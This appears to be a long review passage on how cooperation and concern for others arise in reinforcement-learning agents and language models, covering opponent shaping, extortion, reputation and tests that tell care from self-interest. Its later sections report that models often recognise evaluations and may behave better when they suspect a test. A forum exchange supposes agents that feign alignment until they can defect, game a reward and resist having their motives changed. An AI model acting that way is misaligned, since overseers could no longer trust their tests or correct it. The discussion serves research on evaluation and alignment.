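1. A fixed neural network turns each agent's energy into five numbers that both agents can see. The network's settings are random, but identical for the two agents.
2. The Possessor learns to reverse this process on itself. It knows its own energy and its own expression, so it can train a second network, a decoder, to recover the energy from the expression.
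3. It applies the decoder to the Partner's expression and estimates how hungry the Partner is.
4. Half of the Partner's estimated drive counts towards its own.

In the row of five positions, runs lasted the following number of steps on average:

| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the Partner's expression, no coupling | 356 | 368 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
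| Sees the expression and has the coupling | 2,625 | 1,125 |

A Partner that begins at its set point and never eats lasts 333 steps, so the uncoupled Possessors probably gave their Partners almost no food. Letting the Possessor observe the decoded energy instead of the raw expression made no significant difference.

In the last column, coupled agents kept their Partners alive longer than uncoupled ones did, even though an untrained decoder produces arbitrary estimates. This did not happen in the simple food-sharing game, and the researchers suspect it has to do with energy varying continuously. A random network's output still changes when the Partner's energy changes, so feeding might sometimes lower the estimated drive by luck. The results also varied widely between training runs. With coupling alone, the margins of error for trained and untrained decoders overlap, so training the decoder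 clearly helped only when the Possessor could also see the expression.

This experiment shows that an agent does not need direct access to another's state if the two are built alike. The Possessor did not have to learn what the Partner's expressions meant, because they meant the same as its own. If the Partner had used a different network, the decoder could have mistaken a starving Partner for a well-fed one, and the coupling would then have rewarded the Possessor for the wrong thing. Yoshida and Man did not test such a pair. Animals of one species share many expressions, but an AI system and a person are not built alike in this way.

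### Judging others by one's own reward

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* applies a similar idea to the games in which earlier agents could see each other's rewards. During training, each agent sees what the others observe and do, but only its own reward. It learns to predict that reward from its own experience, then uses the same model to estimate what it would have earned in another agent's place. These estimates replace the others' true rewards in the formulas for benevolence, social value orientation or inequity aversion.

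The clearest test is a game called Escape Room. With five agents, three must pull a lever together to open a door. Each agent that pulls loses 1 point and each agent at the open door gets 10, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish learners never pull the lever, because only others benefit. Benevolent agents that estimated the others' rewards reached 17, as did agents with access to the true rewards. The estimating agents had learned the value of reaching the door from their own exits.

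In Cleanup, the most successful design combined inequity aversion with a forecast of how well each agent was about to do. Earlier agents had been kept from eating because they treated a cleaner as poor even when apples were about to grow nearby, and the forecast corrected this mistake. Each of the five agents got about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The group's total was only about 12 per cent below the total for the benevolent group, in which the poorest agent got nothing.

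With this design, however, cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed when agents could see only a window of 15 by 15 cells, because the forecasts came from different parts of the map and agents reacted to reward gaps that did not exist. Benevolent agents coped better when the estimates influenced how strongly each action was reinforced instead of being added to the reward. In Harvest, agents with access to true rewards still gathered more apples, though most of the extra apples went to one agent.

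The researchers also tested agents that valued the same thing differently. Two of five agents in Cleanup valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1, so the others' estimates of their rewards were wrong. Agents that relied on these estimates still divided the returns more evenly than agents given the true rewards. But no group gave more apples to the agents that valued them more, even when the true values were available, so it is unclear how much harm the wrong estimates could do. The test also did not include agents that needed different things. An agent that has only ever needed apples, for example, has no way to estimate how much a thirsty agent values water.

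### When concern is not returned

The agents described so far mostly trained with others that had the same kind of reward. In Albarracin, Mikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, we can see what happens when only one player cares. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that it expects to bring about outcomes it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. Both aims enter a single quantity, expected free energy (G), which the agent tries to keep low. The researchers' agents minimise a mixture of their own and their partner's:

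G = (1 − λ) · G(self) + λ · G(other).

The agents play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The researchers fix λ in advance. An agent needs a higher λ to resist exploiting a cooperator than to help a defector. If the partner is certain to defect, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 4, which raises its λ-weighted reward when λ is above 0.2. If the partner is certain to cooperate, the agent loses 2 points by cooperating and gives the partner 3, so λ has to be above 0.4.

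The first version of the study, from February 2026, placed the change from defection to cooperation at about λ = 0.24. A later revision corrected the analysis and placed it at about 0.45 for two identical agents. In the revised simulations, pairs cooperated in 20 per cent of rounds at λ = 0.3, 53 per cent at 0.4, 83 per cent at 0.5 and 99 per cent at 0.7.

The revision also tested caring about a partner separately from predicting it. Agents with λ = 0 never settled into cooperation with their own kind, whether or not they learned about their partner's habits from its moves. Agents with λ = 0.6 that used the same prediction method cooperated with each other in 95 per cent of rounds. Similarly, Yoshida and Man's agents did not help when they could only observe hunger. In the first version, learning about the partner slightly reduced cooperation among agents with little concern. In the revision,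 it increased cooperation by at most about 6 percentage points when the partner was cooperative.

Fixed concern left the agents open to exploitation. Against a partner that always defected, an agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating, even though it predicted the defections almost perfectly. It earned 0 points a round while the partner earned 5. Cooperating still gave the agent a higher reward than defecting, because the partner's 5 points were worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 to it, whereas mutual defection was worth 1.

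Albarracin and colleagues also found that agents with quite different concerns sometimes behaved alike. Agents that wanted their partner to lose points defected in every round, and purely selfish agents defected in 99.9 per cent of rounds. An agent with λ = 0.3 that planned one round ahead cooperated in 47 per cent of rounds with a partner that copied its previous move. When the agent planned two rounds ahead, this rose to 95 per cent, about the same rate as between two agents with λ = 0.6. The agent's concern for its partner had not changed, but it could now foresee that its partner would cooperate in return.

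### Giving more to those who help

A concerned agent could protect itself by helping only those who help it. Kong, Huang and colleagues, in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, designed agents on this principle in 2024. Their method, called LASE, has each agent give away part of its reward, and whatever it gives, it loses. The size of the gift depends on how much the recipient's latest action benefited the giver:

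1. The agent estimates the future reward it can expect, given what everyone has just done.
2. It makes the same estimate for each other action that a particular player could have taken, and averages these estimates according to how likely it thought each action was. To predict the player's actions, it converts its own view of the world into a guess at what the player sees.
3. It subtracts the average from the first estimate, then divides the result by the difference between the player's best and worst possible actions and by the number of other players. If the result is negative, it gives nothing.
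4. It learns from the reward it has kept plus any gifts it has received.

Suppose there are two players, and the partner's help is worth 3 points to the agent. If the agent predicted a 50 per cent chance of help, it gives away (3 − 1.5)/3, or half, of its reward. At 90 per cent, it gives away only a tenth. An agent that predicted its partner perfectly would therefore give nothing to a reliable helper. In practice the predictions were imperfect, and in Cleanup an agent gave more to a player that always cleaned than to one that always went for apples.

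Two LASE agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma learned to cooperate with a probability of about 0.93. The payoffs were those of a donation game with b = 1.2 and c = 0.2, so the benefit was six times the cost, twice the ratio in the running example. In a small version of Cleanup and three other grid games, LASE did at least as well as inequity-averse agents, even though the inequity-averse agents could read other agents' rewards directly.

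Kong and colleagues also report that LASE makes Cleanup fairer. In the run they describe, one of four agents did all the cleaning and gathered no apples, and the others rewarded it with gifts. Equality, where 1 means that everyone has the same, was 0.80, against 0.50 for agents trained on the group's total reward. The 0.80 must include the gifts, since equality in apples alone cannot exceed 0.75 when one player in four has none. A gift is only a number added to the cleaner's learning signal, so the cleaner still ended up with no apples.

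When a single LASE agent joined three selfish learners, its gifts led one of them to clean while the LASE agent gathered apples. An agent trained to maximise the group's reward ended up cleaning alone and got nothing. LASE therefore resisted exploitation, but the arrangement looks more like exchanging reward for work than concern for the worker. The agent gives according to what a player has done for it, not what that player needs, although Kong and colleagues describe the gift rule as a model of empathy. The cleaner learns to clean because it receives a share of the others' reward.

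### Installed concern and emergent helping

In each of these studies, the designers built in the concern for others, or in LASE the rule for giving, and the agents learned how to help. Nobody programmed them to carry food to an immobilised partner or to take a fair share of the cleaning. The form of the concern matters, because benevolence can leave one agent with nothing and a dislike of inequality can stop everyone from eating. The experiments do not support the hope that agents will come to care about each other simply by living together. The selfish agents in the control conditions had the same partners and opportunities but did not learn to help.

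One reply is that concern for others is built into brains too. Byrnes's account of innate social drives and Preston and de Waal's account of parental care both imply this. Albarracin and colleagues cite evidence that people with stronger interpersonal traits of psychopathy tend to have differences in a particular nerve tract, which suggests that concern for others depends partly on specific brain structures. A mother's concern for her child is no less genuine because natural selection gave her the capacity for it. By the same reasoning, we cannot dismiss an artificial agent's concern merely because an engineer wrote its reward formula.

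The reply is right about origins, but brains and these agents differ in what is built in. Genes cannot give a child a list of other people's rewards, so the child has to learn what others feel from outward signs. Most of the agents above received others' rewards or needs as exact numbers. The agents that had to estimate them were closer to the human case, but sharing identical expressions or reward functions made the estimation much easier.

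A person's social drives affect what they feel and learn throughout life, whereas in the reinforcement-learning experiments, concern for others affects the agent's reward only during training. Once training ends, the agent acts on what its network has learned, and removing the concern from the reward would not change its behavior. A Possessor that had learned only to pass food at certain moments might keep doing so after the food had stopped reaching the Partner. Albarracin and colleagues' agents instead weigh the partner's outcome every time they choose, though only in a game with two possible actions.

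If animal brains do have built-in concern for others, natural selection put it there. A designer can write concern into an agent's reward without selection favouring it first, but later selection could still remove it. The agent with λ = 0.6 earned nothing against a defector that earned 5 points a round, so a training process that copied the higher scorer would copy the defector.

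## Cooperation as a self-interested strategy, and how to tell it from concern for others

An agent with no concern for others will still cooperate if it would lose more later by refusing to help than it would gain now. Selection removes such an agent less easily than one with fixed concern for others, because the self-interested agent can stop helping partners who give nothing back. As long as cooperation benefits the agent itself, the two kinds of agent can behave identically.

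### When repetition makes helping pay

Suppose that after each round of the donation game there is a chance δ that the same two players meet for another round. One of them plays tit-for-tat, which means that it helps in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. For the other player, helping now costs c. In return the tit-for-tat player will help in the next round, if there is one, which is worth δb on average. Helping therefore pays when

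δb ≥ c, or δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round, δ, must be at least one third for helping to score as well as refusing. Adding up the points over the whole game gives the same threshold. A player who always helps a tit-for-tat partner expects (b − c)/(1 − δ) points in total, while a player who never helps gets b once and then nothing. Helping is better at δ = 0.5, where the totals are 4 and 3, but worse at δ = 0.2, where they are 2.5 and 3. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the chance of another round in place of relatedness.

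Above the threshold, both mutual help and mutual refusal can last. Refusal can last because a player gains nothing by helping a partner who never helps back. Whether agents end up cooperating depends on how they learn and which partners they meet.

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and played them all against each other. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, was the simplest program in both of his tournaments and won both. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner within a match, but it won on total points because it cooperated with every program that cooperated in return and lost little to the rest. Entrants to the first tournament knew that each match would last 200 rounds. In the second, Axelrod made the ending random so that nobody could plan to defect in the last round.

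Axelrod then asked whether selection could produce reciprocity without a human designer. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1987), he wrote each strategy as a string of 70 genes that set its move after every possible history of the last three rounds. Twenty random strategies played against eight programs chosen to represent the tournament entries. High scorers left more offspring, with some mixing and mutation, for 50 generations. Most runs produced strategies that resembled tit-for-tat. In 11 of 40 runs, the evolved strategies scored well above tit-for-tat by exploiting one of the eight programs. The genes only linked past moves to the next move, and fitness was the strategy's own score, so this early relative of population-based training produced cooperators that had no preference about the other player's points.

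### Opponent shaping

Ordinary reinforcement learners do worse than Axelrod's strings. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) had pairs of agents learn a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 a round and mutual defection −2. These are the payoffs of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, minus 2 points a round, so the threshold for δ is one half. The agents' discount factor (δ) was 0.96, well above that threshold, so cooperation could have served their interests. Yet agents that learned in the usual way defected almost constantly, averaging −1.98 a round. Each treated its partner's current policy as fixed, and early in training a partner acts more or less at random, so it does not reward help.

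Opponent shaping means learning to act in ways that influence how the other player learns. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course *Cooperative Agents* explains it with two friends who want to go to a concert together, one preferring Bach and the other Stravinsky. If the friend who prefers Stravinsky only ever turns up for Stravinsky, the other gains nothing by choosing Bach and learns to choose Stravinsky too.

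Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, gives an agent this kind of foresight. Call the settings of the two agents' networks θ₁ and θ₂, and their expected total rewards V₁ and V₂. At each update, agent 1 does the following:

1. It predicts the other agent's next learning step, on the assumption that agent 2 simply moves towards more reward for itself: Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the size of the step.
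2. It works out its own expected reward after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).
3. It adjusts θ₁ to raise this number, taking into account that a change in θ₁ also changes the step that agent 2 will take.

Suppose agent 1 becomes slightly more inclined to return help. Agent 2 now gets more reward for helping, so its next learning update makes it more likely to help, which benefits agent 1. Unlike an ordinary learner, a LOLA learner takes this benefit into account when computing its own update.

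When Foerster and colleagues gave the agents exact calculations of V₁ and V₂, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat about 81 per cent of the time and averaged −1.06. LOLA agents also learned to cooperate in the Coin Game, where two players on a small grid each gain a point for any coin they pick up and lose two when the other player takes a coin of their colour. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour, compared with about half for ordinary learners. The LOLA agents' share fell to about 60 per cent when they had to infer each other's policy from behaviour instead of reading it directly.

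V₁ has no term for the other player's welfare. When a LOLA agent met an ordinary learner, both did better than two ordinary learners would have, but the LOLA agent gained more, averaging −1.28 to its partner's −1.54. LOLA also has a technical weakness, which *COLA* (2022) describes as arrogance. Each agent assumes that the other is an ordinary learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, both assume this wrongly and neither allows for the other's attempts to shape its learning.

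### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a simpler rule. An action's advantage is the amount by which it beats what the agent could expect on average from that position. Training pushes an agent towards actions with a high advantage for itself, as usual, and then adds a second push proportional to

(sum of the agent's own past advantages) × (the other player's advantage now),

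where older advantages count for less. The sign of this product gives four cases:

| | The outcome is good for the other player | The outcome is bad for the other player |
|---|---|---|
| **The game has gone well for the agent so far** | Action becomes more likely | Action becomes less likely |
| **The game has gone badly for the agent so far** | Action becomes less likely | Action becomes more likely |

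If the agent's past advantages add up to 2 and its present action is worth 1.5 to the other player, the product is 3, which encourages the action. If the past advantages add up to −2, the product is −3, which discourages it. The rule builds a kind of reciprocity into the learning process, because the other player's gain counts in favour of an action after good treatment and against it after bad treatment. An agent with a fixed weight w on others' points always counts that gain in the action's favour.

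In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents played much like tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also proved that earlier shaping methods, including LOLA, contain the same product of advantages in a less obvious form. The rule needs much less computation than LOLA. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the rule to language models, which the next section covers.

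### Extortion

An agent that can steer another's learning may steer it towards an unfair outcome. For example, a player in the donation game might never help after a refusal, and help only 60 per cent of the time after being helped. A partner who always helps gets 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 points a round, while the player gets 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. A partner who always refuses gets nothing. If the game is likely to continue, the partner's best choice is to keep helping, even though the player earns three times as much. William Press and Freeman Dyson described this type of strategy, called extortion, in 2012.

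Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, trained agents that discovered it for themselves. Their method, M-FOS, treats a whole game as a single move in a larger game. After each game the opponent learns a little, and the M-FOS agent chooses the policy it will use next. It tries to maximise its total reward over 100 such games, and it needs no knowledge of how the opponent learns. With the same payoffs as in the LOLA experiments, the average results per round were:

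| Opponent | M-FOS agent | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA agent | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against an ordinary learner, the M-FOS agent played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. The learner adjusted too slowly to keep up and scored below −2, the score it could have guaranteed by always defecting. Lu and colleagues also tried an opponent that could see the next M-FOS policy and calculate the best reply. The M-FOS agent extorted that opponent too, averaging −0.71.

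*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports that every shaping method it compared produced extortion-like policies in repeated games of this type, so the result is not unique to M-FOS. The agent's objective matters more than the shaping method. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an M-FOS agent rewarded for the average score of all players shaped its partners into full cooperation. Some human players will accept a loss to punish an extortioner, which can make extortion unprofitable. The learning agents did not develop this defence.

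A researcher who had only watched M-FOS agents play each other would have seen nearly perfect cooperation. The extortion appeared only with weaker partners.

### Cooperation that grows out of mutual extortion

The most recent work uses no special learning rules. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents whose networks take in the whole history of the current game before each move. This lets an agent adapt to its partner during a game without any change to its network, which researchers call in-context learning. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly generated fixed strategy, and could tell which kind of partner it had only from how the partner played. Each agent tried only to maximise its own reward, and the agents came to cooperate with one another.

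Weis and colleagues took the process apart to find out why:

- An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to work out, within a game, which strategy it was facing, and to switch to the best reply.
- They froze that agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, since a partner that adapts to whatever it meets will adapt to extortion too.
- They then trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards helping more, and both ended up cooperating.

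Cooperation disappeared when the researchers told agents at the start of each game who their partner was, and also when they removed the fixed strategies and let agents train only with one another. In both cases the agents no longer needed to work out what their partner was like, so they did not learn to adapt during play. That adaptation had made each agent open to pressure from the other, and without it they settled into mutual defection.

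In this experiment, the variety of partners alone was enough to produce steady cooperation among agents that valued only their own points. This complicates the proposals to train many agents together in varied worlds, because a developer who saw cooperation emerge in such a world could not conclude that the agents had begun to care about others.

### Reputation

In a large population, an agent may never meet the same partner twice, but helping can still serve its own interest if there is a public record. Suppose every agent is labelled good or bad, and agents help only partners labelled good. An agent that helps loses c and keeps its good label. If q is the chance that it will meet another partner who sees the label and acts on it, helping is worthwhile when qb > c. In the running example, q must be above one third, the same threshold as for repeated play.

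The rule for assigning labels is called a social norm. Under the Stern Judging norm, an agent earns a good label by helping a good partner or refusing to help a bad one, and a bad label by doing the opposite. Agents can therefore punish defectors by refusing to help them, without losing their own good standing.

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether simple learners would discover how to use such labels. Ten agents played the donation game in random pairs, 200 times an episode, under Stern Judging. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy successful neighbours, had predicted about 70 per cent cooperation under this norm when b was five times c. The learners cooperated hardly more than they did under a useless norm that labelled everyone bad. Even when b was ten times c, they reached only about 40 per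 cent. A good label benefits an agent only once everyone agrees on what the labels mean, and defection had usually taken over by then.

Two changes helped. The first was to replace two of the ten agents with fixed ones that helped only good partners, and the other eight learned to do the same. The second was to reward agents partly for the score their policy would get against itself, which resembles Alger and Weibull's "what if everyone did this?" term. The second change alone raised cooperation to about 75 per cent at most, because some agents learned to treat "bad" as the label that deserved help. With both changes, making 5 per cent of the population fixed agents was enough for cooperation to reach at least 90 per cent.

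*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) reports better results without either change. Populations of 500 learners came to cooperate under Stern Judging and one other norm, but fell into mutual defection under the others. The details of the learning algorithm strongly affected the results, which may explain the earlier failures.

Chiva Gil says one strength of the method is that it works on agents with no intrinsic motivation to cooperate, since a good reputation benefits them. This makes it suitable for a marketplace of AI systems with different owners, where nobody can inspect or alter everyone else's reward, but it is a poor way to produce care. Under Stern Judging, an agent that helped a partner with a bad label would lose its own good label, so the agents in Anastassacos and colleagues' study learned to refuse such partners, whatever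 the reason for the label.

### Two motives behind one behaviour

Suppose two agents play a donation game in which helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 3. Their partners play tit-for-tat, and each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. The first agent values each of its partner's points at half of its own, so it gains 0.5 by helping even if the game ends at once. The second values only its own points, and helps because giving up 1 point now brings it an average of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points in the next round. Both agents help every time and get the same score, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching more rounds of the same game.

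In a 2022 forum discussion, one participant suggested training agents of different abilities and goals together, with other agents' rewards included in each agent's own, so that they would learn to cooperate with equals and be compassionate to the weak. Another replied that the agents might come to value cooperation for its own sake, or might learn to maximise their own reward and help others only because the reward depended on it. Agents of the second kind would look aligned until they found a better way to get the reward. If they were rewarded for the satisfaction of all agents, for instance, they could create trillions of new agents that were satisfied by anything they did, and whose satisfaction would outweigh that of the real ones. Offering agents chances to defect during training would expose this motive, but only until they could work out that they were in training. After that, they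 would cooperate until they could profitably defect in the real world.

The proposer answered that training reinforces whatever habits and goals led to reward, and that a trained agent may come to care about those rather than the reward itself. Evolution, for example, selected people for leaving descendants, yet people want sweet food and are moved by big eyes. "Don't kill the other agents" is a simple rule with a very predictable reward, so an agent might learn it early and firmly. If the agent acquired such motives before it could reason about its reward or its trainers, it would later use its intelligence to serve those motives and would resist having them changed.

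Both stories are coherent, and they differ mainly in the order in which an agent learns things. The reply is most plausible for an agent that learns everything inside the games. It is weaker for a system that already knows what reward and training are before its first game, as a modern language model does. The reply also depends on training instilling the right motive. A rule against killing is much narrower than compassion, and an agent that had learned only the rule might keep others alive while treating them badly. In Brennan and colleagues' experiments, further training on tasks alone reversed learned good conduct, which is another reason not to assume that an early motive will last.

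### Tests that would separate them

To separate the two motives, an experimenter needs situations where helping no longer benefits the helper. The table gives the predictions for a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, where the caring agent values the other player's points half as much as its own.

| Situation | An agent that helps only for its own score | An agent that values the other's points |
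|---|---|---|
| Both players know that this is the last round | Refuses | Helps |
| Nobody observes or records the choice | Refuses | Helps |
| The partner can never repay | Refuses | Helps |
| The partner always helps and never retaliates | Exploits the partner | Helps, unless exploitation becomes very profitable |
| A new type of partner replaces the familiar one | Helps only if the newcomer can reward or punish it | Helps if its concern covers the newcomer |

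One test is whether an agent still cooperates in a round it knows is the last. A self-interested agent should refuse, since its partner can't return the help later. If both players reason this way, helping in the round before gains them nothing either, and the same logic applies all the way back to the first round. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that constant defection is the only equilibrium when both players know the number of rounds. But a self-interested agent can pass this test if it doesn't recognize the last round. Every game in Weis and colleagues' experiment lasted exactly 100 rounds, and their self-interested agents still learned to cooperate. The researchers had expected networks of that size to treat 100 rounds much like an endless game. A fair test would first check that the agent recognizes the last round, for example by seeing whether it stops taking actions that only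 benefit it later. No experiment described so far did this.

**No observer or record.** The river-cleaning agents whose reward included a concern for reputation largely stopped cleaning when they became anonymous, as expected of agents that help for the sake of reputation. In both reputation experiments, populations whose records labelled everyone bad did not learn to cooperate. But these populations had the useless records from the start of training, so the results show only that agents needed informative records to learn to help. Testing the motive of an agent that already helps would require removing the record after training.

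One way to tell concern for others from self-interested cooperation is to see whether an agent helps a partner who can never repay it. Yoshida and Man's food-sharing game came close to this test, because the Partner could not act at all, and it distinguished coupled from uncoupled agents as predicted. But the researchers tested the agents in the same situation they had trained in. A more informative test would train agents with partners who can repay, then pair them with one who can't. Humans may one day be unable to repay AI systems, as a later section discusses.

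One test is whether an agent exploits a partner when it can do so at little risk. M-FOS agents failed this test badly with ordinary learners. But Duque and colleagues' results show that passing it does not prove concern for others. In the Coin Game, they paired trained Advantage Alignment agents with a player that cooperates unconditionally. An agent that calculated its own advantage would have taken every coin, but these agents cooperated, even though they had learned by a rule designed to raise their own return. They may have carried over a habit from training, in which taking the other player's coins had gone badly for them.

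An experimenter can learn more by varying how much the agent gains from exploiting its partner. Suppose exploitation gains the agent g points and loses the partner h points. An agent that values each of the partner's points at w of its own should refrain as long as wh is greater than g. With w = 0.5 and h = 3, it gives up a gain of 1 point but takes a gain of 2. If the agent switched at the same ratio of g to h across many games, that would be better evidence of a stable weight on the partner's welfare than any single kind act, because a habit would probably not produce this pattern.

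One test is to change the type of partner. M-FOS agents cooperated with their own kind and exploited everyone else, as self-interested agents would. By contrast, Albarracin and colleagues' agents, which had a fixed concern for others, kept cooperating even with a partner that always defected. A failure to cooperate with a new type of partner is harder to interpret, because the agent may care only about partners like those it trained with, or it may want to help but lack the skill.

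Most of this evidence comes from agents whose rewards the researchers wrote, and it shows that some of the tests can detect a difference when there is one. It is harder to apply the tests to agents whose motives nobody designed, such as those that might come out of an evolved population or a league of social games, and nobody appears to have put such an agent through the whole set. The order of the steps would also matter, because a test becomes part of the agent's training if the agent learns from the result. An agent that loses points each time it helps without getting anything in return may stop helping, whatever it valued at first.

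### Looking inside the agent

Behavioural tests would be less necessary if researchers could read an agent's motives from its network. Wang and colleagues could do something like this with their evolved reward networks, which had only 14 numbers. The policy networks that choose the actions are far larger, and nobody can interpret them just by looking at their numbers.

A common technique is to train a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from the activity inside a network. If a probe can predict how well the partner is doing, the network represents the partner's welfare. That is only cognitive empathy, which an extortioner also needs. During training, Advantage Alignment keeps a running estimate of the other player's expected reward and uses it to improve the agent's own reward.

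Evidence of concern would come from how information about the partner's welfare affects the agent's choices. A researcher could look for one signal in the network that tracks the partner's welfare and another that tracks the agent's own expected reward, then change one while holding the other fixed. An agent that values the partner's welfare should help more when the researcher makes the partner seem worse off, even if its own expected reward stays the same, whereas a purely self-interested agent should respond only to changes in its own expected reward.

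In a cooperative game, the partner's welfare and the agent's own reward rise and fall together, so they are hard to tell apart inside the network. The network may store a single signal for both, in which case there is nothing to separate, and what the agent would do if the two diverged is undetermined. Researchers would have to collect data from situations where they do diverge, which are the same situations that the behavioural tests require. Inspecting the network could then show whether an agent that passed a test represented the partner's welfare at all, which behaviour alone cannot show.

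### When the agent recognises the test

All the behavioural tests assume that the agent takes the situation at face value. A calculating agent that suspects it is in an experiment has a reason to help even in the last round, or when nobody seems to be watching, because the experimenter is watching and may retrain it. Language models, unlike small game-playing agents, have a concept of an experiment, so this problem can arise when testing them.

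In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, with 1,000 prompts and conversations drawn from both. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. In the same year, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of the conversations in an automated audit.

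Recognising a test also changes how models behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to act covertly against their instructions. Covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent. The trained models also reasoned more often about whether they were in a test, and the researchers found that such reasoning itself made covert actions rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they suspected a test. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model talked so much about testing in Apollo Research's early trials that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

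These measurements concern misconduct in general, not help for other agents, but the same doubt applies to any test of kindness. Experimenters can make the test look more like ordinary use, though a capable model may still notice small clues. They can also estimate, from the model's reasoning or internal activity, how likely it thinks it is being tested, and check whether it helps less when it believes the situation is real, which an agent that values the other's welfare would have no reason to do.

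## Language models trained in social games

The game-playing agents in the previous sections had no social habits before training, so their cooperation came from the training or from a reward someone had designed. A language model already has social habits from human text and from its training as an assistant. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Fontana and colleagues in which three older models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5) played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against opponents that defected at different rates. Without any training in the game, all three cooperated at least as much as the typical human player.

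A study of game training therefore needs to compare the model before and after that training. It also helps to compare the trained model with a copy given the same amount of training on something unrelated, because any further training can change a model's behavior.

Language also lets players make promises, argue and lie, so one agent can change what another does without any change to the other's network.

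### One trained agent among four untrained ones

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single cooperative agent could talk its teammates into cooperating. It used the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, the members of a team argue in turn for a choice and then vote. Each team gains 3 points if both choose black and loses 3 if both choose red. If they choose differently, the team that chose red gains 6 and the other loses 6. Payoffs are multiplied by three in round five, by five in round eight and by ten in round ten, which makes late betrayal tempting. Two teams that always cooperate by choosing black earn 150 points between them.

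The training had three steps:

1. Kimi-K2, a large model that had averaged 127 points in a preliminary comparison, played 10,000 games against nine kinds of opponent. A prompt asked it to argue persuasively for cooperation. Each game came with one of five stories, such as a country deciding whether to join a vaccine-sharing programme.
2. The researchers kept only the examples in which Kimi-K2 chose to cooperate and appealed to everyone's welfare, whatever the other team had done. They discarded reasoning based on retaliation or purely on results.
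3. They trained Qwen3-14B, a smaller model that had averaged 25 points, to reproduce the remaining text.

The experiment tests whether cooperative talk, once a model has learned it, affects others. Qwen3-14B learned by imitation rather than from its own score, and no process replaced worse players with copies of better ones, so the experiment doesn't test whether selection in games produces cooperative agents.

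Hsing and colleagues measured cooperation in games with stories, or an abstract set of rules, that the training had not included. Teams of five untrained Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds. The rate was 62.2 per cent with one trained agent and four untrained ones, and 95.6 per cent with five trained agents. A single trained agent had more effect than Kimi-K2 in the same position, whether or not Kimi-K2 had a cooperative prompt. The trained agent also had more effect than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with an ordinary prompt, but not more than Gemini with a cooperative one.

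As a control, the researchers gave Qwen3-14B the same kind of training on about 10,600 examples of general reasoning. Five control agents playing together cooperated in only 31 per cent of rounds, so the trained agents' cooperation came from the content of the dialogues. The evidence that this content also caused the effect on teammates is weaker. One control agent among four untrained ones raised cooperation from 25 to 41 per cent, more than two fifths of the rise that one cooperative agent produced. Adding more control agents brought the rate back down to about 30 per cent, so some of that rise may be chance. The effect of a cooperative agent also depended on the story used in the game. In a separate set of runs, one cooperative agent raised cooperation from 38 to 80 per cent when the teams were requesting computer chips, but only from 32 to 36 per cent when they were setting tariffs.

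The researchers then stopped the trained agents from arguing, but still let them recommend a vote and cast one. With one trained agent, cooperation fell from 62 to 38 per cent, and with four it fell from 98 to 50. Hsing and colleagues conclude that the arguments spread cooperation. But four agents are a majority in a team of five, so they could have made their own team cooperate every time without persuading anyone. Either the four voted differently when they couldn't argue, or the 50 per cent includes an opposing team that mostly defected.

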